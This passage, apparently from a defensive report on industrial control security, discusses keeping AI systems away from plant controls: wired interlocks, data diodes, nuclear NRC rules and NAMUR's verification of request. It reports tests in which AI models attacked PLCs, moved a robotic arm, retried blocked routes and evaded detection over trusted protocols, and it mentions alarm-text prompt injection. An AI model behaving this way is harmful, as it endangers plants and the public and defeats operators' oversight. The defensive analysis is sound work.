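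CISA's *Schneider Electric Triconex TriStation and Tricon Communication Module* relays the manufacturer's advice to keep controllers in locked cabinets, never leave them in PROGRAM, and have operator stations show an alarm whenever the key is set to PROGRAM. These measures are sensible, but staff have to keep following them for as long as the equipment runs. Schneider also advises owners to put safety systems on isolated networks, which is an architectural restriction only if no cable connects those networks to any other.

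### Local and remote switches

Many motors have a switch with two positions, LOCAL and REMOTE. In LOCAL, only the buttons beside the motor can start it, which protects a technician working on the machine. In REMOTE, the motor takes commands from a controller or the control room. Manufacturers can build this switch in two ways that look the same from outside.

Suppose the waterworks fits its pump with a switch that has a LOCAL position. In the wired version, the PLC's start signal runs through the switch's contacts. Turning the switch to LOCAL opens them, so nothing the PLC does can start the pump. In the software version, the switch is only an input to the PLC, whose program ignores remote start commands while the input reads LOCAL. Anyone who can change the program can remove that rule.

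An engineer can check whether the protection is in the wiring or in the PLC's program by turning the switch to LOCAL and, with everyone clear of the pump, forcing the PLC's start output on. If the pump starts, the protection is in the program. The wiring diagram should also show which it is, if the diagram is up to date.

Even the wired version is a poor permanent defence against an AI system. In LOCAL, it also blocks the PLC's ordinary commands, so a person has to start the pump whenever the tank runs low. It also doesn't protect the setpoint. If an AI system raises the target to 4.5 metres while the switch is in LOCAL, the PLC starts filling the tank to that level only when the technician finishes and turns the switch back to REMOTE.

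### What held in the Booz Allen tests

The American consulting firm Booz Allen tested how well such barriers hold against current AI models and published its results on 6 October 2026, according to the Greek news site Infocom. The tests took place in an isolated laboratory in Virginia that resembled a factory, with hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Its network was divided into business, intermediate and production zones. The testers gave the models the boundaries of the networks and some general directions, but no engineering documents.

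Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that the models reached all eight of Booz Allen's objectives. The fastest intrusion it describes took just over 16 minutes from the break-in at the network's outer boundary to the model's first actions in the control zone. In the last test, a model found the robotic arm and moved it.

At the plant, a single gateway for the supervisory software held open sessions with 14 devices, including every PLC that the model had identified. The gateway had already authenticated itself to all of them, so whoever controlled it could send them commands without logging in again. They could also change what the operators saw on their screens. An owner might install an AI system on such a gateway because all the measurements are there, and give it only tools for reading. A mistake in those tools' permissions could then expose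 14 devices at once.

Firewalls, network separation and security software slowed some actions and blocked others. One controller at first rejected a stop command. On one run, a local-control setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. This is encouraging evidence for protections at the machine, but it is only one run. Help Net Security calls the barrier a "local setting", which could mean a wired switch or a value stored in the motor drive. A model with enough access might be able to change a stored value, but not the wiring.

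When an action was blocked, the models often tried a different method or route, so a barrier that stops one attempt may only delay an attacker. Delay can help if staff notice the attempt and can respond, but 16 minutes leaves them little time. Infocom adds that the models became harder to detect when they used the equipment's own protocols and connections that the plant already trusted.

Booz Allen also required the models to wait for human approval before exploiting any flaw or causing any physical effect, which kept the laboratory safe. The tests therefore don't show what the models would have done unsupervised, or how often a plant operator would have refused approval, since the people giving it were running the experiment. An intruder would leave the rule out. An owner can adopt a similar rule for an AI system that has real duties in a plant, but the equipment, or something in front of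 it, has to reject unapproved commands.

*The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, sets out further limits of the tests. Booz Allen chose the environment and the objectives and did not name the models, and no one has yet independently replicated its results. The firm also has a commercial interest in the subject, having announced a product in September for defending against autonomous AI attackers (Booz Allen, 2026). It calls its findings preliminary and says that the effects on a real plant would depend on factors including its equipment and mechanical safeguards. So far there is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Help Net Security cites a Dragos report of an intrusion in Mexico in which commercial AI identified a water-sector system as a possible way into OT, but Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

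Reaching eight objectives out of eight also doesn't show how often an attempt succeeds. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this more directly by giving AI agents network access to real PLCs that controlled simulated processes. The agents achieved and sustained a harmful physical condition in 75 of 240 runs, or 31.3%. In 98 runs they never obtained a valid reading from the PLC, and in 62 they wrote to the process without reaching the final objective. In the remaining five, they got a reading but made no write that could affect the process.

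The agents failed in almost 70% of attempts, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 31.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be about 85%. This is only a rough estimate, because the success rate varies with the model and the equipment. Still, the agents succeeded at least once with every combination of the four PLCs and four processes, so none of these controllers provided dependable protection by itself.

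### A model as gatekeeper and a range check in the device

In a later experiment, reported in *Stinging the Swarm*, Dell'Omo and Voltani (2026) got a much better result for the defence. They placed a gate called Talos between attacking AI agents and a simulated pump controller to inspect every request. A small language model made 32% to 40% of the gate's decisions, depending on the test group, while fixed rules handled mechanical cases such as requests that followed an earlier refusal.

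Talos permits reading but refuses writes to setpoints, parameters and any unrecognized register. It also lets stop commands through, even from untrusted agents, because blocking an emergency stop could be dangerous. When the gate classifies an agent as hostile, it silently redirects that agent to a decoy twin of the controller, which accepts every write without affecting any equipment. The original controller has its own range check, which rejects values outside normal operating limits.

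Dell'Omo and Voltani ran 2,400 agents against this system, all instructed to cause damage. The gate passed 1,427 writes towards the controller, which accepted none of them. The gate had classified 1,421 of these writes as harmless, and the other six were stop commands. About a quarter of the agents ended up at the decoy, so the gate and the range check had to handle most of them throughout.

The results strongly support using two layers. The agents were all hostile, and the model-driven gate let through more than a thousand of their writes, but the device rejected every write that reached it. The range check doesn't use a language model, so text that misleads the gate won't necessarily affect it. Dell'Omo and Voltani conclude that the two layers together are "airtight".

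That conclusion goes further than the evidence. About nine in ten of the attempted writes used 65,535, the maximum for a register, which almost any range check would reject. A more realistic test would include harmful values that look normal. At the waterworks, a device that accepts targets between 2.0 and 3.5 metres would reject both 4.5 metres and one centimetre. But a faulty AI system could still move the target up and down within that range all day and wear out the pump. Preventing that requires a limit on how often or how fast the target may change.

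The gate deliberately passed the six stop commands, but the device refused them along with everything else. Perhaps the agents had sent them incorrectly or the range check was too strict. All the agents were hostile, so the experiment can't show how many legitimate commands the device would have refused. A controller that rejected every write would have earned the same perfect score but been useless to operators. Plants need to know how often a device accepts harmful commands and how often it refuses legitimate ones, especially for stop commands.

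The large number of agents may also make the result look more precise than it is. If the 1,427 writes were independent and typical of real attacks, zero acceptances would put the true acceptance rate below about 0.2%, with 95% confidence (using the common approximation of 3 divided by the number of trials). But all the agents used the same language model and pursued the same objective against one family of simulated device, limits that Dell'Omo and Voltani acknowledge. The experiment is therefore closer to many repetitions of one attack than to a sample of the attacks a plant might face.

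### Which of these protections are architectural

The TRITON case suggests a stricter test for equipment. A protection is architectural if no software change, including a change to the device's own firmware, would let the write take effect. The table applies this test to the waterworks.

| Protection | What enforces it | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Mode key that firmware reads | Controller's firmware | Access policy |
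| Range check in the PLC | PLC's firmware or program | Access policy that limits values |
| LOCAL switch as an input to the PLC | PLC's program | Access policy |
| LOCAL switch wired into the start circuit | Open contacts | Architectural for the pump, but not for the setpoint |
| Float switch wired into the pump's power supply | Rising water opens a contact | Architectural limit on overfilling |
| Safety controller on the control network | Network rules and the controller's firmware | Access policy |
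| Safety controller with no link from outside | Absence of a cable | Architectural for the safety settings |

The float switch is the simplest of these devices. It has no address, password or program, and it stops the pump at 3.6 metres regardless of what the PLC does. But it doesn't prevent anyone from changing the setpoint, and it doesn't help the town if an AI system lowers the target to one centimetre and the tank runs dry. Wired protections guard against particular outcomes that an engineer has anticipated. An AI system with a write path to the PLC could still cause harm that no such device covers.

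Firmware protections have some advantages over wired ones. A range check can let an operator choose any sensible target, while a float switch has a single trip point that a technician has to adjust by hand. A mode key that firmware reads can block new programs and still let the controller answer requests for data. These are good reasons to use both kinds, with the wired ones reserved to prevent outcomes that the owner can never accept.

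An owner could also build a mode key that physically disconnects the safety controller's network cable. With the key in RUN, no message could reach the controller, even if its firmware had a flaw. But the same cable carries the measurements and alarms that staff or a monitoring AI use. To keep receiving those, the plant would need a separate link that can only carry data out.

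## One-way links at nuclear plants

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, has recommended one-way links since 2010. Its guidance sorts a plant's digital systems into levels and lets data flow only outward from the most sensitive ones. An AI system in the plant's offices can then receive measurements, but nothing it sends can reach the reactor's safety systems. In practice, plants can choose other layouts, and one in the industry's own template has only a firewall directly in front of the safety systems.

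### Defensive levels

A federal regulation from 2009 requires each plant to protect the computers and networks it uses for safety, security and emergency preparedness. The plant explains how it will do this in a cybersecurity plan, which the NRC must approve. The NRC published one template for the plan, Regulatory Guide 5.71, in 2010 and revised it in February 2023. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, published the other, *Cyber Security Plan for Nuclear Power Reactors* (NEI 08-09), in 2010. NRC staff describe their guide as one acceptable approach, and a plant may use other methods that satisfy the regulation.

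According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026), 54 of the 55 operating plants based their cybersecurity plans on Revision 6 of NEI 08-09, the industry's template, and one used the NRC's guide. InfraShield (2026), a company that advises nuclear operators on cybersecurity, reports that the NRC has approved Revision 7 for plants that want to adopt it, and names the Salem/Hope Creek and Prairie Island sites as early adopters.

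The levels in these documents run in the opposite direction from the Purdue model, so Level 4 is the most protected level, whereas in the Purdue model it is the business network. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Uni-Directional Communications (Not Implemented in Software)* (2021), a letter from the independent experts who advise the NRC, summarizes the rules in the 2010 guide. All digital safety systems belong at Level 4. Data may flow only one way, from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, and hardware should enforce the direction. A device may not start a connection to a device at a higher level.

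The Nuclear Energy Institute leaves each plant to describe its own layout and offers two hypothetical examples. Both have four levels, with the safety systems in Level 4 and the site's security systems in Levels 3 and 4, but the one-way hardware is in a different place in each.

| Boundary | NRC guide of 2010 | NEI example with a diode below Level 3 | NEI example with a diode around the safety systems |
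|---|---|---|---|
| Safety systems to Level 3 | One-way hardware | Firewall and intrusion detection | Diode or no connection |
| Level 3 to Level 2 | One-way hardware | Diode or no connection | Firewall rules around the security systems |

The difference matters when deciding where to install an AI system. Suppose a plant has its only diode below Level 3. An AI system at Level 2 has no route to the safety systems, even if the firewall further in fails. If the plant moves the AI system to Level 3, perhaps because it needs faster data, only firewall rules separate it from the safety systems. It is then restricted by permission rather than by the design of the connection, even though the diode and firewall haven't changed. It is unclear from the count of 54 plants how many have one-way hardware directly around their safety systems.

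### Why the committee distrusted firewalls

The advisory committee wrote its letter to persuade the NRC to insist on one-way hardware when it reviews a reactor's design. The cybersecurity review comes later, when the manufacturer may be ready to build the control system or already installing it. Changing the layout at that stage could require an amendment to the plant's licence, causing delay and expense.

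The committee gave several reasons for not relying on software to protect the boundary. It argued that security software protects only against attacks that somebody has already observed. Running such software on the computers that control and protect a reactor could also disrupt critical functions, and the software would need constant upgrades, any of which might introduce malware. The protective software may itself be vulnerable. The committee cited a backdoor in a widely used firewall that let outsiders read supposedly secret communications.

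The point about known attacks applies better to antivirus programs than to firewalls. A firewall that passes only a short list of permitted messages doesn't have to be programmed to recognize particular attacks, and it doesn't have to run on the reactor's own computers. The backdoor argument is much stronger, because even a perfect set of rules is useless if a flaw in the firewall lets an intruder bypass them, and the plant's staff can't find such a flaw by reading the rules.

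Firewalls are also harder to check. The Nuclear Energy Institute calls diodes and air gaps "deterministic", in contrast to firewalls, whose behaviour depends on a set of rules. A plant can describe a diode boundary in its plan in a single line, but if it uses a firewall, it has to state the criteria the firewall will apply. Somebody then has to confirm that the installed rules match those criteria, and again after every change.

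NRC staff rejected the committee's recommendation. They said that the document the committee wanted to amend was guidance for reviewers and couldn't impose a specific design, and that one-way communication belonged in the later cybersecurity review. The committee replied that applicants would remain free to choose their own hardware. When the NRC revised Regulatory Guide 5.71 in 2023, partly in response to the letter, it added references to a separate guide on computers in safety systems. Gavrilas (2023) writes in *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1* that the revision explains how an applicant could use both guides to meet cybersecurity requirements through design features. This makes early planning easier but doesn't impose the requirement the committee wanted.

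Designers of newer reactors have moved towards the committee's position anyway. The committee reports that the applicants behind two designs, NuScale and APR-1400, had adopted one-way hardware. Sandia National Laboratories' *Design of Defensive Cybersecurity Architectures for Sodium Fast Reactors* (2026) sorts a reactor's systems into security zones by the importance of what they do, and recommends that designers of advanced reactors consider the zones as early as the system-level design. Slides from Sandia (2026) describe three steps under RG 5.96, the NRC's guide for such reactors. Designers first try to remove the harmful consequence. For accidents that remain possible, they use the passive layout of the network to prevent access. They add active security controls only for systems that an attacker could still reach.

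### How a diode works

A data diode works because sending light and detecting it require different parts. *Data Diodes* (Niedermaier, 2026), a set of teaching notes written with AI assistance, describes the usual construction. A computer on the plant side receives readings from the plant network as electrical signals. A light source, typically a laser or LED, turns them into pulses of light, which travel out through a single glass fibre. On the far side, a photodetector turns the pulses back into electrical signals for a second computer.

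The outer side has no light source facing the plant, the plant side has no detector facing out, and no return fibre runs between them. An intruder or an AI system could take complete control of the outer computer and rewrite all its software and still have no way to signal to the plant, because firmware cannot add a missing laser. The mode key on the TRITON controllers failed because altered firmware could ignore it.

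An ordinary fibre connection has two fibres, with a light source and a detector at each end, so an engineer could make a crude diode by unplugging one fibre. This often fails at first because many network ports shut down when they detect no incoming light. The sending port then needs a dummy light source on its own side, or electronics that work without an incoming signal. Somebody could also easily plug the second fibre back in. A purpose-built diode has no light source or detector for the return direction, so adding a fibre wouldn't restore it.

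### Copying a historian across the gap

Most plant software can't use a diode directly, because it relies on the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which needs traffic in both directions. Before sending any data over TCP, a client sends an opening request, the server confirms it, and the client acknowledges the confirmation. Across a diode, the opening request arrives but the confirmation can't come back, so the client retries a few times and then stops without sending any readings. Even if the connection could open, the client would need regular acknowledgements and would stop sending when none arrived.

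The simpler User Datagram Protocol (UDP) sends packets without waiting for a reply, so it can cross a diode. However, a computer on an ordinary local network finds the destination machine's hardware address by sending a request to the other machines on the network. Across a diode, that request would get no reply, so an engineer has to enter the address by hand.

A unidirectional gateway solves the TCP problem with software on both sides of the diode. A gateway could copy the waterworks' historian as follows.

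1. A program on the plant side connects to the historian over TCP and asks for the latest readings, as any other client would.
2. The historian sends the readings and the program acknowledges them. The TCP connection ends here.
3. The program packs the readings into numbered packets and sends them through the diode without expecting a reply.
4. A second program, outside the plant, checks the packets for damage, puts them in order and drops duplicates.
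5. The outer program opens a new TCP connection to a second database, the replica, and writes the readings there.
6. The AI system queries the replica.

When the AI system asks for the water level, its query reaches only the replica. The plant's historian answers only the program beside it. That program could perhaps write to the historian or even to the PLC, but nobody outside can instruct it to. The AI system therefore receives data from the pump and sensor but cannot affect either of them, whatever the software settings. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in January 2026, recommends the same arrangement, with the replica in a DMZ and strong authentication for anyone who queries it.

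The AI system could still damage the replica if its account allowed changes. The pump would keep running normally, but staff who relied on the replica might see false values until somebody restored it from the original, so a read-only account is still worthwhile. The diode also passes text as well as numbers. An alarm message containing a planted instruction could cross it and mislead the model, but the model would have no tool or connection for changing the setpoint.

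The main inconvenience is that the AI system can't request new data. If it would predict pump failures better with vibration readings every second instead of every minute, a person has to change the export list on the plant side. This is slow, but it means an employee decides what data leaves the plant.

### How much data goes missing

Because no acknowledgement comes back, the sender cannot detect a lost packet. But plant operators can estimate the losses in advance and decide how much effort to spend on reducing them.

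Take a plant that exports 10,000 readings a second, each 20 bytes long. This comes to 200,000 bytes, or 1.6 megabits, a second. (Packet headers add a few per cent.) Niedermaier gives speeds for diodes from 10 megabits to 10 gigabits a second, so even a slow one has capacity to spare. If each packet holds 1,000 bytes, the plant sends 200 packets a second, with 50 readings in each. Over a day this makes

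200 × 86,400 = 17,280,000 packets.

Suppose one packet in 10,000 disappears, perhaps because the receiving computer is briefly too busy to read it. The plant then loses about 1,728 packets a day, which contain 86,400 readings. This hardly matters for a forecast of water demand, but it could matter a great deal if one of the missing packets held the only record of a short pressure surge.

The simplest remedy is to send every packet twice, which doubles the traffic. If losses are independent, the chance of losing both copies is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million. The expected loss then falls to about one packet every six days.

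Forward error correction adds less traffic. For every ten packets, the sender adds an eleventh, in which each bit records whether the corresponding bits of the other ten add up to an even or an odd number. If one of the ten is lost, the receiver can reconstruct it from the rest. The receiver cannot recover a missing packet if another in its group of eleven is also lost, but the chance of this is about one in 1,000. With this method, traffic increases by 10% and the plant loses about 1.7 packets a day.

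Both calculations assume that losing one packet makes it no more likely that the next will disappear. Real losses often come in bursts. The correct probability of losing both copies is

*P*(first lost) × *P*(second lost | first lost),

and during a burst the second factor may be close to 1. The same 1,728 packets a day could result from about 86 pauses in which the receiver stops reading for a tenth of a second and misses 20 packets in a row. If the sender transmits each copy immediately after the original, nearly every copy falls into the same pause. Sending the copy five seconds later works far better, because a packet would then disappear only if its copy met a different pause.

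| Method | Extra traffic | Packets lost a day, independent losses | Packets lost a day, pauses of 0.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send once | None | 1,728 | 1,728 |
| One extra packet for every ten | 10% | 1.7 | Nearly 1,728 |
| Send twice, copy straight after | 100% | 0.17 | Nearly 1,728 |
| Send twice, copy five seconds later | 100% | 0.17 | 0.17, if the pauses are unrelated |

A five-second delay doesn't help with long interruptions. If the outer computer restarts after an update and is offline for ten minutes, it misses 120,000 packets, or six million readings. The plant-side program can fill such gaps by storing the day's data and resending all of it at night. Otherwise, someone outside has to notice the gap and call the plant.

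Packet numbers help the receiver detect missing packets. If packets 5,001, 5,002 and 5,004 arrive, 5,003 is missing. The receiver can then mark the gap in the replica instead of filling it with estimates, which the AI system might treat as measurements.

The receiver can't tell from packet numbers that the sender has stopped, because no later packet arrives to show a gap. The plant-side program therefore sends a heartbeat, a small packet at a fixed interval, such as once a second. If three in a row fail to arrive, the receiver marks all its values as out of date. Without a heartbeat, a dead link at a waterworks could be mistaken for steady readings, particularly if the historian exports a value only when it changes. The replica would keep showing the last water level, say 3.0 metres, while the tank emptied. A heartbeat shows only that the program and the link are working, so each reading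 also needs the time the sensor took it.

### Taps and signal splitters

A plant can also get one-way data by copying signals that its equipment already exchanges. A passive network tap, a small optical device fitted into a fibre connection, diverts part of the light to a monitoring computer. The tap needs no electricity, so the original connection keeps working during a power failure, as long as enough light still reaches the normal receiver.

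At the waterworks, the operator screen regularly requests the water level from the PLC. If a fibre link joins the two, taps on both fibres would give a monitoring computer the request and the reply, and it could work out the level without sending anything. Light can travel backwards through a fibre tap, but if the connection has a separate fibre for each direction, light sent into the monitoring port would reach a laser rather than a detector, so it would not be received. The owner still has to choose the tap carefully, because some powered models can insert packets into the connection.

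Many network switches have a mirror port, which sends a monitoring computer a copy of all traffic, exactly the same data it would receive from a tap. But the copying depends on the switch's software, and an administrator may be able to make the port accept traffic as well, so the one-way restriction is an access policy.

Taps deliver only the data that other devices request. If the operator screen never requests the motor's temperature, the monitoring computer won't receive it. The computer also can't read encrypted traffic without the keys.

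An isolated analogue signal splitter works even closer to the equipment. Many sensors report a measurement as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps. For a tank four metres tall, the current could be

*I* = 4 + 4*h* milliamps,

where *h* is the water level in metres, so a level of 3.0 metres produces 16 milliamps. The splitter receives this current and produces two copies, one for the PLC and one for the monitoring system. Inside it, a transformer or a light source and detector pass the signal on without an electrical connection, so a short circuit on the monitoring side doesn't disturb the PLC's reading.

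The copied signal carries no addresses, passwords or commands, and it gives the AI system a water level reading that doesn't depend on the PLC. If an intruder makes the PLC report a false level, the two readings will disagree. But each measurement needs its own splitter and wiring, which is reasonable for ten important measurements but hardly for 10,000. Some sensors also use the same two wires to carry a digital signal that technicians use to change the sensor's settings. A splitter that passes this signal in both directions could let the monitoring side change those settings, so the owner should choose one that blocks it.

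### What a diode can't do

A manufacturer's engineer who watches a pump through a diode can see that a setting is wrong but can't correct it. Somebody on site has to fix it, which is much easier at a nuclear plant staffed day and night than at a remote pumping station. The team outside also can't restart or update the gateway's program on the plant side. Niedermaier advises against diodes where a plant needs remote access or engineering connections.

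Diodes also cost more than firewalls. A gateway needs a computer on each side and software for each kind of database or protocol the plant uses, and somebody has to maintain both sides. Niedermaier also considers diodes more complex at first. An owner who only wants to export a few temperature readings may reasonably decide that a signal splitter or a well-maintained firewall is enough.

None of this equipment ensures that the data is correct. If the level sensor sticks at 3.0 metres, the gateway will keep delivering that reading with no lost packets, and the heartbeat will arrive on time. An intruder inside the plant could also send false readings through the diode. In either case, the AI system might recommend something harmful. Comparing several sensors and checking whether values are physically possible can help catch false readings.

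According to the NCSC, a diode ensures that data flows in only one direction, even if a setting is wrong, but it doesn't examine the data. If a plant uses a diode to bring in untrusted files, software on the plant side still has to open them, and a malicious file could exploit a flaw in that software to take control. For stronger protection, the NCSC would expect hardware to check at least the structure of the content first.

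It also warns against installing two diodes in opposite directions with software between them to manage the exchange, which it calls an "anti-pattern". Suppose the waterworks adds an inward diode so that the AI system can request extra readings. A program on the plant side receives each request, fetches the readings and sends them out through the original diode. Each diode still carries data in only one direction, but together with the program they form an ordinary two-way connection. The protection now depends on the program's rules instead of the hardware, so the AI system's output can reach the PLC if the program has a flaw or if somebody later extends it to accept setpoints.

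The NCSC also mentions UDP with suitable network rules as the simplest way to make traffic flow outward only. This is cheap and may be adequate for a low-risk site, but over an ordinary cable the one-way restriction is still an access policy. For higher-risk sites, the NCSC suggests considering hardware.

Hardware has an advantage during an attack. A plant that suspects an intruder may want to cut its outside connections, but this also cuts off the people and systems that monitor it from outside. The NCSC notes that a plant may be able to keep a diode's outward link running while it isolates everything else. An AI system could then keep watching for faults when operators need help, although staff should check more closely that the values it receives are plausible.

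### Will operators add a bypass?

Critics of one-way links object that people who can't do their jobs through a diode will find a way around it. An engineer tired of driving to the site might connect a mobile modem to the plant network, or a technician might run a cable between the gateway's two computers to make updates easier. Commands could then travel through the modem or the cable, and an inspection of the diode alone would not reveal the problem.

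The Nuclear Energy Institute's *NEI 08-09, Revision 6, Addendum 7* (2018) lists five pathways for an attack on an important device: physical access, the supply chain, portable media, wired communications and wireless communications. A diode blocks only the inward direction of one wired connection. Software updates still have to enter the plant, often on portable media, and an AI system could have written or altered a file that a technician carries in.

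The institute's template requires staff to look for hidden connections by walking through the plant and, where practical, tracing each communication line to its end. They electronically test any line they can't follow physically, waiting for a scheduled outage if the test might disrupt operations. They have to record and correct any undocumented connection. Staff also check that nobody has attached unauthorized equipment to the network, and they normally reassess all security controls at least every 24 months.

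Government inspectors provide a further but limited check. Under the NRC's *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10 Cybersecurity* (2026), they verify that a plant has maintained its defensive layout, and they may choose one-way devices and firewalls for closer examination. They examine at least three critical systems, and the standard inspection takes about 70 hours on site. In 2026 the interval between inspections rose from two years to three, and the NRC expects to carry out 19 a year instead of 27. A bypass could therefore remain in place for a long time if the plant's own staff didn't find it.

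The NRC Office of the Inspector General reports that two rounds of inspections since 2022 identified hundreds of performance deficiencies, so plants don't always follow their plans. The total doesn't separate unauthorized connections from other deficiencies, such as missing paperwork, so it can't be used to estimate how often plants bypass a diode.

Some new connections are deliberate and sensible. Staff at the Wolf Creek plant have to make roughly 200 climbs a year to check about 170 places in the pipework for trapped gas. InfraShield describes a project there that uses wireless ultrasonic sensors instead, starting with 50 locations. The plant concluded that these sensors were not critical digital assets, the devices subject to the strictest rules. That may well be correct, but this classification determines how much protection a new connection receives. InfraShield says nuclear operators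 are also exploring AI agents to help classify equipment. If an agent wrongly labelled a device as non-critical and an engineer accepted the label, the AI would weaken the plant's defences without sending a command.

Firewalls can also be bypassed, since a rule that an administrator adds for one afternoon may stay in place for years. But that rule appears in the firewall's configuration, where somebody can review it, while a modem behind a cabinet may not appear in any record. Nuclear plants can prevent hidden connections better than most sites because they have engineers on site, locked cabinets and people whose job includes tracing cables.

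## A separate monitoring channel in chemical plants: NAMUR Open Architecture

Nuclear plants use one-way links mainly to protect their most sensitive systems. The chemical industry's NAMUR Open Architecture (NOA) includes a similar channel to get more data out of plants, and adds a return route for proposed changes. An AI system connected only to the outgoing channel can monitor a plant but not operate it. If the return route is added, the AI can change setpoints, although each request has to pass a series of checks.

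NAMUR is an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, such as chemicals and pharmaceuticals. According to de Leeuw's *NAMUR Open Architecture Introduced at ARC's Orlando Forum 2017*, it dates from 1949 and had 145 members at the time. Its working groups publish recommendations, numbered with the prefix NE, on what users need from automation equipment.

### Why chemical companies wanted a second channel

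A control system collects the measurements it needs to run the process. Many sensors and analysers also produce data about their own condition, such as whether a pH sensor needs calibration. *MTP and NOA* (2021), a joint report by the industry bodies NAMUR, ProcessNet, VDMA and ZVEI, calls this "stranded data" because plants could use it only with great effort.

Much of the effort arises because the parts of a control system depend closely on each other. Pakala and Diedrich (2024), in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, explain that adding new technology to an existing plant would require the various manufacturers to make changes at every level. Owners are also reluctant to alter a control system once they have validated it, which means showing by tests and documents that it does what the process requires. But AI software needs plenty of data and changes often. *NOA*,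 published by PROFIBUS & PROFINET International, which now hosts the standard, gives this conflict as the reason for the design.

In November 2016, NAMUR first proposed leaving the control system unchanged and adding a second channel for monitoring. It planned five recommendations.

| Number | Subject | Date |
|---|---|---|
| NE 175 | Overall concept | July 2020 |
| NE 176 | Information model | June 2021 |
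| NE 177 | Security zones and security gateway | April 2021 |
| NE 178 | Verification of request, the return route | March 2025 |
| NE 179 | Aggregating server, which gathers the data | Not yet listed |

NAMUR's list of current recommendations has entries as recent as March 2026 but doesn't include NE 179.

### Security zones and the way out

NE 175 keeps the existing control system in its own domain, called core process control, and adds a second domain for monitoring and optimization. *NE 177 is newly published* (NAMUR, 2021) describes three security zones: core process control, on-premises monitoring, and off-premises monitoring. An AI model would be in the on-premises monitoring zone if it ran on a server beside the plant, or in the off-premises zone if it ran in a cloud service.

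Data leaves the control zone through a security gateway. NE 177 requires a one-way flow through the gateway, with no feedback path. It also defines two protection profiles, BASIC and EXTENDED, which achieve different levels of security based on the IEC 62443 standards.

NAMUR calls the one-way passage a diode, but it doesn't have to be the kind of hardware that nuclear plants use. According to PROFIBUS & PROFINET International, the gateway can be a second path beside the control system's firewall, or part of the same firewall with extra rules. In the second case, the one-way flow is an access policy that an administrator could change. Phoenix Contact's *Implementation of the NOA concept in process technology* says that manufacturers must follow security standards such as IEC 62443 when they develop devices with the diode's function. This should make faults rarer, but a firewall could still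 carry a signal inward.

Two plants could therefore both follow NOA while only one has an architectural restriction. An owner who wants to rule out writes by design needs to know how the gateway is built as well as which recommendation it follows.

### One vibration reading from pump to dashboard

Suppose a vibration sensor on a pump's bearing measures 4.5 millimetres per second. The reading could reach an AI model as follows.

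1. The sensor sends the reading over HART, a digital signal that many field devices carry on the same two wires as their analogue measurement.
2. A NOA server on the plant side reads the signal and translates it into OPC UA. It attaches a standard description of the measurement and its unit.
3. An aggregation server collects readings from all the NOA servers and passes them to the security gateway.
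4. The gateway sends them out to a buffer network, with no route for a reply.
5. The AI model compares the reading with earlier ones and estimates how worn the bearing is.
6. A dashboard tells the maintenance team that the bearing probably needs replacing within three weeks, and somebody orders the part.

The description added in the second step follows NOA's information model, PA-DIM. NAMUR's *NE 176 is newly published* (2021) explains that sender and receiver must both know the format and meaning of each value. If another manufacturer's sensor reported the same vibration as 0.18 inches per second and the AI model read the number as millimetres per second, a worn pump would appear to be barely vibrating. With a shared information model, software can compare pumps of different makes without an engineer writing a translation for each one.

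A sensor that the owner adds only for monitoring can send its readings by radio straight to the monitoring domain, so they never enter the control system. NAMUR published separate requirements for such sensors, NE 183, in 2022. But vibration also depends on the pump's speed, so the AI model may still need speed data from the control system, and that data has to come through the gateway.

The second channel can affect the control system if the owner installs it carelessly, although the joint report claims that it cannot affect the system's availability or security "under any circumstances". Technicians also use HART to change a sensor's settings, so a NOA server that reads a device over HART may be able to write to it. The AI can't exploit this while the server is behind a one-way gateway. If an engineer put the server outside the gateway because they thought its data was only for monitoring,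 the AI might be able to change the settings. A level sensor with the wrong measuring range would send false readings to the controller, which would act on them.

### How a proposed change gets back in

Suppose the AI model calculates that the bearing would last longer if the pump ran more slowly. With only the outgoing channel, it can only show this advice on the dashboard. A separate function, verification of request, can take the proposal into the control domain. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* describes the function as intended to return recommendations "in a highly automated manner" without endangering the plant's safety or availability.

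NE 178 defines a sequence of six steps but not how to carry them out. In *An Edge–Native Industrial Verification of Request System for Secure and Plausible Control*, Zhao, Schoon and colleagues (2026) built all six on one industrial computer and connected it to a laboratory plant that includes a stirring unit called HC10.

| Step | What the system does | Rule or method in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
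| Authentication and authorization | Establishes who sent the request and whether they may make it | Certificate, password and a list of roles |
| Request verification | Checks that the request is complete | Description, equipment and desired change must all be present |
| Mapping | Finds which control values would change | The type of request must match a rule that engineers have defined |
| Propagation | Holds the request until its turn | A queue ordered by priority, which survives a power failure |
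| Acceptance | Checks that the equipment is ready | Key staff present, unit available and idle, no warnings |
| Mapping verification | Calculates the new values and checks that they are plausible | Motor speed no higher than 2,000 revolutions per minute |

Mapping lets the sender make a request without knowing how the plant works inside. The sender asks for a "motor speed configuration" in HC10, and the system finds the matching setpoint. The last step is useful when the sender requests a relative change. A 30% increase from 1,500 revolutions per minute gives 1,950, which is within the limit, but the same increase from 1,600 gives 2,080, so the system rejects it.

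The system rejects a request unless it matches a predefined type and passes every check. If a request would change several values and one of them fails, the system changes none of them. It reports the outcome to the sender without revealing details of the plant, and keeps a log for later investigation.

No one has to approve each request, however. The plant's owner writes the rules beforehand, and the software applies them. Pakala and Diedrich, who worked from a published account of the draft NE 178, report that the draft called for automating the acceptance step and keeping people out of it. The laboratory system checks that key staff are present by reading a true-or-false variable, but staff can be present without having seen or agreed to the request.

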